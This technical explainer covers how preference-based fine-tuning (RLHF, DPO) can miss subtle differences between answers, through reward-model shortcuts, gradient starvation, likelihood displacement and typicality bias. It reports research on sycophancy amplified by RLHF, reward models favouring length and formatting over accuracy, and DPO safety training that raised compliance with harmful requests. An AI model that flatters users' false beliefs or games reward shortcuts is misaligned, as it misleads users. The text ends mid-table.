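# Whether preference-based fine-tuning captures subtle distinctions in model outputs

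## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what counts as a subtle distinction

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. Developers use it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or clarity, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as rules. Researchers disagree about whether the method picks up small differences between answers. Critics argue that it rewards whatever raters notice first, or whatever sounds most conventional, at the expense of finer points of accuracy, tone, viewpoint and portrayal. Others find that it can pick up very small differences when the training data contain them.

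*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the scoring models that preference-based fine-tuning relies on, opens with two answers that show how small such a difference can be. Each describes Schrödinger's cat in one sentence, as a cat sealed in a box with a radioactive atom that is, in a manner of speaking, both alive and dead until someone looks. One answer correctly presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. The other replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong because entanglement concerns linked particles where the state of one affects the state of the other. The two sentences match in length, tone, grammar and confidence, but a physics student would want only the correct one.

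### From sampled answers to a trained model

The best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that can already answer questions. A model trained only on web text mostly continues whatever it receives. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), such a model completes a line about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then runs on into scraps about executive orders and calendars. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on example answers to produce a reference model. For each prompt, they sample two or more answers from the reference model for raters to compare. Sampling is random, so the answers differ, sometimes in substance and sometimes in a single word. If no sampled pair differs on some point, raters never get to judge it.

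Raters then see the answers side by side and pick one. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight grades, but Lambert notes that developers often reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. The winning answer may still be wrong, since it only has to be preferred to the other answer shown. The label also doesn't record why the rater chose it. A rater who picks the superposition answer because of the physics and one who picks it by guessing produce identical entries in the dataset.

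The next step turns these verdicts into a score. Developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

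The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means minimising the following loss over the dataset $D$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

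A pair with equal scores contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the loss falls towards zero as the preferred response's lead grows. The gradient on the score gap has a size of one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs the model orders wrongly, and little for pairs it already orders correctly with confidence. When raters disagree about a pair, the gradients cancel at the score gap where the predicted probability matches the share of raters who chose each response.

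Finally, developers train the language model itself against the reward model. At this stage it goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$, because the mathematics treats it as a probability distribution over answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

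The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and should also keep the answers varied.

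The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It drops out when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

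After perfect training, the odds of one answer over another depend on their odds before training and on the gap between their scores divided by $\beta$. A $\beta$ below one magnifies that gap.

Reaching this optimum by reinforcement learning is laborious, since developers have to train several models and keep sampling from the policy as it changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and insert this into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward constant $Z$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

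$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so there is no separate scoring step. In theory, DPO and conventional RLHF lead to the same optimum, but results in practice are mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites later studies that found DPO inferior.

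By 2026, human raters were one of several sources of judgments. According to Lambert, many new projects skip human data and use another language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric that lists what a good answer to the particular prompt should contain. Developers also build pairs automatically. In mathematics, they prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. In instruction-following exercises, if the prompt asks for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g", they prefer a poem that does this to one that doesn't. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models. Alongside these methods, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers without comparing them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls it the dominant way of training reasoning models.

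Preference tuning is still used for the qualities that no program can check. Lambert describes these as style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", so subtlety is central to the method, and critics say this is also where it is weak. The boundary between what can and can't be checked can move, though, since a rubric or an answer key could catch the entanglement error if its author thought of it.

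### How small a subtle distinction is

A subtle distinction is a difference between two answers that matters to the task or the user but is small in wording, hard to notice or valued by few raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer the better answer. Distinguishing that share from 50% takes about 780 judgments, given a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. With a gap of 2, 88% of raters prefer the better answer, and about a dozen judgments are enough. The last column below applies the formula for the optimum, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers the same probability.

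| Score gap | Raters who prefer the better answer | Judgments needed to rule out a coin toss | Odds of the better answer after perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 314,000 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 780 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 130 | 150 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | about 35 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | about 12 | 485 million to 1 |

For small gaps, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

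A 55% share can arise in quite different ways. Every rater might lean very slightly towards the better answer. One rater in ten might know the physics and always choose correctly while the other nine guess. Or 55% of raters might firmly prefer one style of answer while 45% just as firmly prefer the other. The score gap is 0.2 in each case, so a difference that is small in the reward model's scores may be obvious to some of the raters.

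The figure of 780 also assumes that hundreds of people judge the same two sentences about a cat, whereas training pools evidence from many different pairs. The reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so if 780 different pairs share a feature (one answer uses its technical term correctly, the other does not), every judgment adds to the evidence about that feature, even with a single rater per pair. Thousands of pairs are therefore more than enough, statistically, to detect a weak preference that recurs across them. Pooling doesn't help with an error that appears only in answers about Schrödinger's cat. It also requires the reward model to represent the feature as the same thing from one prompt to the next, which is difficult when a misused word in physics looks little like a misused word in contract law. The feature must also vary independently of stronger ones, such as length.

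### Where a distinction can get lost

Subtle distinctions can first be lost when raters compare outputs. A rater who doesn't know physics has to guess between two equally fluent sentences about Schrödinger's cat. Random guesses weaken the signal but don't eliminate it. If one rater in ten is an expert who chooses correctly and the rest guess, the correct sentence still gets about 55% of the votes. Errors that raters share are more harmful. If most raters prefer the wrong sentence because "entanglement" sounds more impressive, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score that sentence higher, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

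Even with good labels, the reward model can fail to learn the difference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reward model gave the correct sentence about the cat 4.48 and the version with "entanglement" 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66. If these are read as Bradley–Terry scores, the model ranks the first two answers correctly but predicts that only 50.25% of raters would prefer the correct one. The added clause raises the score by 0.19, while the correct term raises it by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

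Policy training can lose a distinction that the reward model has captured. The policy receives one score for the whole answer, so a small credit for the right term is outweighed by a larger one for an extra clause. The policy is also held close to the reference model, so a better answer that the reference model seldom gives becomes more probable than a familiar one only if its lead in score exceeds $\beta$ times the gap in log-probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which the familiar answer has a score of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the better but rarer answer has a score of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. Although the reward model ranks the two correctly, the better answer becomes the more probable one only when $\beta$ is below about 0.132.

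Averaging over people can lose a distinction even when nobody makes a mistake. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that developers train reward models on the aggregate preferences of many crowdworkers, and they question reducing many people's desires to a single function. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, and another is warm and begins with sympathy. If half the raters strongly prefer the blunt reply and half strongly prefer the warm one, every rater has noticed the difference, but the reward model fits their choices best by giving both replies the same score. Raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects with trained labellers. Some of that disagreement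 will be due to carelessness and some to taste, and a record of which reply each rater chose can't distinguish the two.

### Detecting a difference and keeping a range of answers

Training can succeed in capturing a fine difference between answers and, by doing so, cause the model to stop producing a range of answers.

Xiao and colleagues imagine a pair of answers on which raters split 51% to 49%. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and raters slightly prefer coffee to tea. A reward model that reproduces the split exactly detects this preference, scoring coffee 0.04 higher than tea. If developers then maximise the reward with no penalty, the policy suggests coffee every time. With the KL penalty, and a reference model that gives both drinks equal probability, the outcome depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the 51–49 split. It suggests coffee 60% of the time at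 0.1 and 98% of the time at 0.01, and at 0.001 it practically never suggests tea. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, and they calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the higher-scoring answer $2.6\times10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Rafailov and colleagues expected the penalty to preserve variety, but it does very little at that setting.

These figures describe the optimum of the objective, and real training may stop well short of it. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Finding out how far the range narrows in actual models therefore requires experiments.

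When two answers have exactly equal scores, the exponential factor is one, and the optimum keeps the odds the reference model gave them. This happens with the blunt and warm replies because the raters' opposing preferences cancel out when averaged. But if two raters in a hundred shifted towards the warm reply, creating a near-tie, the blunt one would almost disappear at a low $\beta$.

Narrowing can be desirable. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a misconception held by half the population should not turn up in half of a model's answers. Losing the entanglement sentence would also do no harm, but the tea example is different. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the term mode collapse for unwanted narrowing, in which a policy concentrates on a few high-reward answers and suppresses others that are equally valid. The training objective does not distinguish the two cases, because a score gap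 of 0.04 has the same effect on the odds whether the losing answer is an error or a minority taste.

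## Theory: which differences the training picks up first

Two answers rarely differ in only one respect. The correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat may also be longer or more neatly formatted. The more such differences already explain the label, the less a reward model learns about physics from the pair.

### How a strong feature uses up the gradient

Take a reward model that scores answers on just two features, length and accuracy, with weights $w_L$ and $w_A$. If the winner exceeds the loser by $\Delta L$ in length and $\Delta A$ in accuracy, its lead in score, the margin, is

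$$m = w_L\,\Delta L + w_A\,\Delta A$$

The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the accuracy weight is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_A} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\Delta A$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ depends on the total margin, regardless of which features produced it. Before training, the margin is zero and the factor is 0.5. Once length alone raises the margin to 3, the factor falls to 0.047. The pair then changes $w_A$ less than a tenth as much as it did at the start, even though the answers still differ in accuracy by the same amount. The same factor appears in DPO, where the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the two answers.

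Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analysed a network that sorts examples into two classes. Every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contains a rarer one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Under their assumptions, the score the network gives to the rarer feature alone is at most $\lambda$ times the score it gives to the common one. If the rarer feature occurs in 10% of that class's examples and training stops when the network classifies every example with 99% confidence, its confidence in an example with only the rarer feature is at most 61%. Training to 99.99% confidence raises that limit only to 72%. In an experiment, they brightened every training picture of a dog and darkened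 every training picture of a cat. The network classified all the test pictures altered in this way correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under logistic loss when two features differ in strength and overlap across examples. Bradley–Terry reward models use the same loss, but the proof covers only two features and a network simplified to behave linearly, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation.

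Some preference datasets contain very strong shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested a simple classifier that used only formatting features, such as bold type and hash signs, and excluded length. In one dataset, it had an 83% chance of ranking a random preferred answer above a random rejected one. In another, which the paper presents as an extreme case, the chance was 100%. If formatting predicts every label, a reward model can fit the data without learning anything about content.

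### What it takes to recover the finer feature

The cat and dog pictures all followed the brightness rule, but human preference data usually contain exceptions, which limit the lead a salient feature can gain. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead for length is only 0.41, and each pair in which the shorter answer won keeps a factor of 0.6. An average lead of 3 fits the data only if the longer answer wins 95% of the time. Severe starvation is therefore more likely when an automated judge or a mechanical method of building pairs almost always favors one feature.

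Starvation usually increases the number of judgments needed to learn a fine difference, but doesn't make learning it impossible. The information a comparison gives about a small score gap is proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the score lead one answer has from other differences, such as length. This factor is 0.25 when the answers match in length and 0.045 when length gives a lead of 3. The table applies the formula to a score gap of 0.2, which needs about 780 judgments when nothing else differs.

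| Lead from length alone | Longer answer wins | Gradient factor when it wins | Judgments needed to detect a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | about 780 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | about 1,900 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 | about 4,300 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | about 30,000 |

A lead of 3 thus multiplies the data requirement by about five and a half. The calculation assumes that accuracy and length vary independently.

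*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains why learners pick up finer features as data grows. It treats learning as compression, counting the bits needed to describe a rule once and the extra bits needed for each label the rule fails to predict. Suppose a fine rule takes 1,000 bits to describe. If it shifts the vote from 50% to 55%, it saves about 0.007 bits per label, so it takes some 138,000 pairs to save those 1,000 bits. A rule of the same complexity that shifts the vote to 88% takes about 2,100. Marty and colleagues found the predicted move from simple shortcuts to complex features on a partly synthetic benchmark, though not on preference data.

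Exceptions don't help if the network memorises them. *Gradient Starvation* describes a test in which a network classified handwritten digits as below five or not. The digits' colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. With ordinary training, the network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training set. Colour alone would give about 85%, so the network must have memorised some of the exceptions. Its accuracy on the test set was 23.7%. Penalising large output scores, which keeps the gradient from vanishing, raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The highest achievable accuracy was 75% because the experimenters had deliberately added noise to the labels. They tuned the penalty on the test conditions, so the 68.4% figure is optimistic. Developers usually run preference training for only one or two passes over the data, which leaves less room for memorising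 than the thousand passes in this test.

Developers can also change the data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a small model briefly, finding the examples it is slow to learn, and repeating or rephrasing them for the main model. Another method is to add pairs in which the salient feature does not predict the label. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as length and style had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with human choices. Fine-tuning on such counterfactual pairs reduced the average mismatch between model and human preferences by only 6.9%. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated shortcuts, suppressing length can redirect training towards another.

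Starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant feature stays reliable after training, ignoring weaker ones keeps the network from fitting noise, as *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges. Starvation does harm when features that occurred together in the training pairs occur separately in the answers the model gives once it is in use.

### Distinguishability and priority

A feature can also be slow to learn because the model's internal representation barely reflects it. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) studies this for DPO. It uses an Anthropic dataset with 500 statements that fit a given persona and 500 that go against it. For "agreeableness", one fitting statement is about treating people kindly, and an opposing one is about enjoying confrontations. The model is asked whether it would say each statement, and DPO trains it to prefer "Yes"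 to "No" for fitting statements and "No" to "Yes" for the others.

Before the model answers, it turns each prompt into a list of $d$ numbers, its final hidden state. Im and Li average these lists over the fitting statements to get $\mu_+$ and over the opposing ones to get $\mu_-$. Distinguishability is the distance between the two averages, which they write as a power of $d$:

$$\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert = d^{\Delta}$$

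A larger $\Delta$ means that the two sets of statements lie further apart. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ that converts the hidden state into scores for the next word. With high probability, and provided the hidden states are not too large or scattered, its change after $t$ steps of DPO obeys

$$\lVert W_U(t)-W_U(0)\rVert \le 6\,\beta'\eta\,t\,d^{\,\Delta-1/2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta'$ is DPO's $\beta$ multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 4096$, a distance of 64 gives a bound eight times as high as a distance of 8. The theorem gives only an upper bound on speed, so it doesn't by itself prove that more distinguishable behaviours are learned faster. A companion theorem shows that if the statements cluster tightly enough around their averages, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards the ideal one at a speed at least proportional to distinguishability.

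When developers train several behaviours at once, the behaviours share each update. Write $b_i$ for the difference between the average hidden states of behaviour $i$, $\bar b$ for the mean of these differences, and $b_*$ for the longest of them. Im and Li show that the first DPO update is proportional to $\bar b$, and they define the priority level of a behaviour as

$$P_i = \frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\lVert \bar b\rVert\,\lVert b_*\rVert}$$

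Suppose one behaviour has a difference of length 3 and a subtler one has a difference of length 1. If the two differences point in unrelated directions, the first update improves the stronger behaviour nine times as much as the weaker one (the square of the ratio of their lengths). If they point the same way, it improves the stronger behaviour only three times as much, because training on that behaviour also improves the weaker one. If they point in opposite directions, the first update makes the model worse at the weaker behaviour.

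Im and Li tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They trained the model on five personas separately, ranging from the least distinguishable, "subscribes to average utilitarianism", to the most distinguishable, "subscribes to Buddhism". The loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model. They also trained the model on pairs of personas. The loss for the higher-priority persona fell much faster than the other's when the priority gap was large, but the two losses stayed close when the gap was small. Tests on another open model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results.

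The experiments show that DPO learns some differences earlier than others, but they don't show that preference training misses the later ones. Im and Li prove that if a boundary along $\mu_+-\mu_-$ separates a given share of the examples widely enough, DPO reaches at least that accuracy within a number of steps inversely proportional to distinguishability. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) similarly proves that DPO orders every training pair correctly within a finite time, which grows with the diversity of the concepts in the data. At that point the margins lie between 0.027 and 1.1, so every pair still has a gradient factor of at least 0.25. Distinguishability can also increase during training. Im and Li found that fitting and opposing statements moved further apart after DPO. They regard this as a danger because the trained model then learned reversed labels faster, but it may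 also make fine distinctions easier to learn later.

The theory covers a narrow setting. The answers are always "Yes" and "No", and the distance measured is between two groups of prompts. The theorems don't cover the Schrödinger example, where the model has to distinguish two sentences that answer the same prompt. They also assume that only the last layer is trainable, and the priority formula holds exactly only for the first update. Im and Li expect similar effects in conventional RLHF but did not test for them.

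### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO can learn which of two answers is better and still make the better one less likely. Its loss depends on the gap between their log-probabilities, which can widen even as both answers become less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

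The cause lies in how a language model chooses words. Each word has a vector, and a word's score is the product of this vector and the hidden state. Training on the pair pushes the hidden state along the difference between the two words' vectors, which cancels most of what they have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector records how negative a word is and how emphatic it is:

- "No" is (1, 0)
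- "Never" is (1.2, 1)
- "Yes" is (−1, 0)

"No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1), which points mostly away from emphasis and slightly away from negation. A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.2. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes", ten such steps leave about 24% on "No", 76% on "Yes" and almost nothing on "Never". The DPO loss falls at every step.

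For longer answers, hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states that the model produces at each word of the preferred answer, giving $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected answer, giving $H^-$. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The score is zero for identical answers and strongly negative for answers whose hidden states have nothing in common. The researchers tested it by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, taken from a common preference dataset. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. The risk therefore depends on how similar the model's representations of the two answers are,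 so a pair that differs by one word is not necessarily dangerous.

In an experiment on safety training, displacement made two models comply with more harmful requests. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most such requests, sampled two answers to each request, and used DPO to make refusals more likely. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and another model rated which was better. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new requests. Training on pairs of similar refusals had moved probability to compliant answers, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" had moved it to "Yes".

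They fixed this by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose more than they did with the usual remedy of adding a loss term that trains directly on the preferred answers. But the filter protects the distinction between refusing and complying partly by removing pairs in which both answers are refusals, and those are the pairs that could have taught the model to tell a tactful refusal from a curt one.

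Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is usually harmful. DPO has improved many models, and the probability often moves to an equally good paraphrase. Their analysis covers DPO and similar methods that train directly on fixed pairs. Conventional RLHF should be less vulnerable, because the reward model also scores the third answer whenever the policy produces it, but this helps only if that score is correct.

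### Features that grow because they accompany reward

Suppose the reward model is finished and its scores are fixed. Which properties of answers will become more common when developers train a policy on it? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer this for the optimum of the usual objective. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some property and 0 if it doesn't. With $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty (their paper uses the inverse), the property's frequency changes by

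$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is positive if, among the reference model's answers, those with the property tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. The formula follows directly from the fact that the optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. When training pressure is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, it simplifies to

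$$\text{change} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1-\bar r_0\big)$$

where $p$ is the property's original frequency, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of answers with and without it. Properties that occur in about half the answers move most.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the habit of affirming what a user believes even when it is false. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The sign of the reward gap therefore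 predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, at least for this selection method.

The formula applies to any property, including one that the reward model doesn't score. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers use a bulleted list, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If the reward model scores only correctness, the share of answers with lists still rises as $\beta$ shrinks, from 50% towards a limit of 60%, which is the share among correct answers. If the reward model also gives lists a bonus of 0.1, that limit no longer applies, and at $\beta = 0.01$ nearly every answer has one.

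Covariance can also work against a distinction that the reward model gets right. In the example from RM-Bench, the correct term "superposition" added 0.01 to the score and an extra clause added 0.19. Suppose half of the answers with the wrong term contain such a clause, but only 40% of those with the correct term do. Correct answers then average 0.009 less reward than wrong ones, so moderate training makes the correct term rarer, even though the reward model ranks it higher when the rest of the answer is the same. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.05, training makes the correct term more common instead, because the single best-scoring answer has both the clause and the correct term. Shapira and colleagues note that such reversals can occur in general, because strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring answers, which may not be reflected in averages.

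The same mathematics implies that training amplifies subtle accuracy if it covaries positively with reward, however little it contributes to the score. Rare comparisons in which raters nearly all agree can also favour a fine distinction. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the sign of the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds of their choices. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement to correction in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of votes overall, yet the average log-odds favour correction. These results assume unlimited data and a policy that reaches the optimum, so they predict the direction of change better than its size.

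### What experiments should find

If starvation is the cause, reward models should make most of their mistakes where a salient feature favours the worse answer, and far fewer where the two answers match on that feature. Balancing the training pairs should then help more than adding more unbalanced pairs. In the calculation above, a dataset in which the longer answer wins 95% of the time has to be five and a half times as large as a balanced one to have the same effect. If a reward model still misses a difference after training on plenty of balanced, consistently labelled pairs, starvation isn't the explanation, and the model probably doesn't represent the difference in a usable form.

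Experiments also need to measure learning over time. Im and Li's results imply that after a short run, a model will have learned the salient distinctions but not the subtle ones, even if it would learn the subtle ones later. A test is evidence that training has failed to teach a distinction only if the model's performance on that distinction has levelled off.

Theories disagree about whether nearly identical answers make good training pairs. These minimal pairs should be ideal for a reward model because they remove the competing features, and some later experiments do train on them successfully. In DPO, the same pairs may cause displacement if the model represents both answers alike. Measuring only how often the model ranks the pair correctly would not reveal this, since the ranking can improve while the preferred answer becomes very unlikely. Experiments should also record the preferred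 answer's probability and which answers gain at its expense.

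## Theory: why typical and majority answers gain probability

Even if the reward model has learned every distinction in the data and predicts the raters' choices perfectly, the policy can still end up giving much the same answer every time. That answer may not be the best one, or even the one most raters would choose.

### A bonus for familiar wording

*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, illustrates the problem with a model that receives the same request for a coffee joke five times. Each time, it answers that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The paper traces this kind of repetition partly to the raters. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Raters with these tendencies would prefer the more typical of two equally good answers, a habit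 known as typicality bias. The paper writes the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ measures how well the answer does its job, and the log-probability under the reference model stands for typicality. The weight $\alpha$ is positive if raters favour typical text. The noise term $\epsilon$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels.

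The optimum of the usual objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With this reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ contains a further factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and the two powers combine:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the reference model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, these shares stay the same without typicality bias ($\gamma = 1$). They become about 66%, 24% and 11% at $\gamma = 2$, and about 92%, 7% and 1% at $\gamma = 5$. The effect is strongest for requests with many acceptable answers, such as jokes, stories and descriptions of people. In descriptions of people, the same exponent would make the most common portrayals of social groups even more common.

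The bias also makes it harder for a better but rarer answer to become more probable than a familiar one. This happens only if the rarer answer's advantage in true quality exceeds $(\alpha+\beta)$ times the gap in log-probability. In the toy example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the advantage was 0.25 and the gap 1.9, so $\alpha+\beta$ has to be below about 0.132. Without the bias, developers could meet this condition by lowering $\beta$, but if $\alpha$ is 0.15, the familiar answer stays more probable however low they set $\beta$.

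The formula also raises the probability of stock phrases relative to ideas that people express in many ways, because the exponent acts on exact wordings rather than on ideas. Suppose half of the reference model's coffee jokes use the mugging pun, always in the same words, and the other half use a different pun in ten equally common wordings. At $\gamma = 2$ the mugging pun's share rises from 50% to 91%.

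### How large the bonus is

To estimate $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tends to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.57 ± 0.07 using log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base. Neither model has had any preference training.

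These numbers don't belong in the formula for $\gamma$ as they stand. The fit uses the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. If 0.57 applied to whole answers, every extra token with a log-probability of −1 would cost 0.57 in score. An answer ten tokens longer than its rival would lose by 5.7, and only 0.3% of raters would choose it. For answers of equal length, the fix is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of tokens:

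| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ with 0.57 inserted directly | $\gamma$ for 200-token answers | $\gamma$ for 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.03 | 1.3 |
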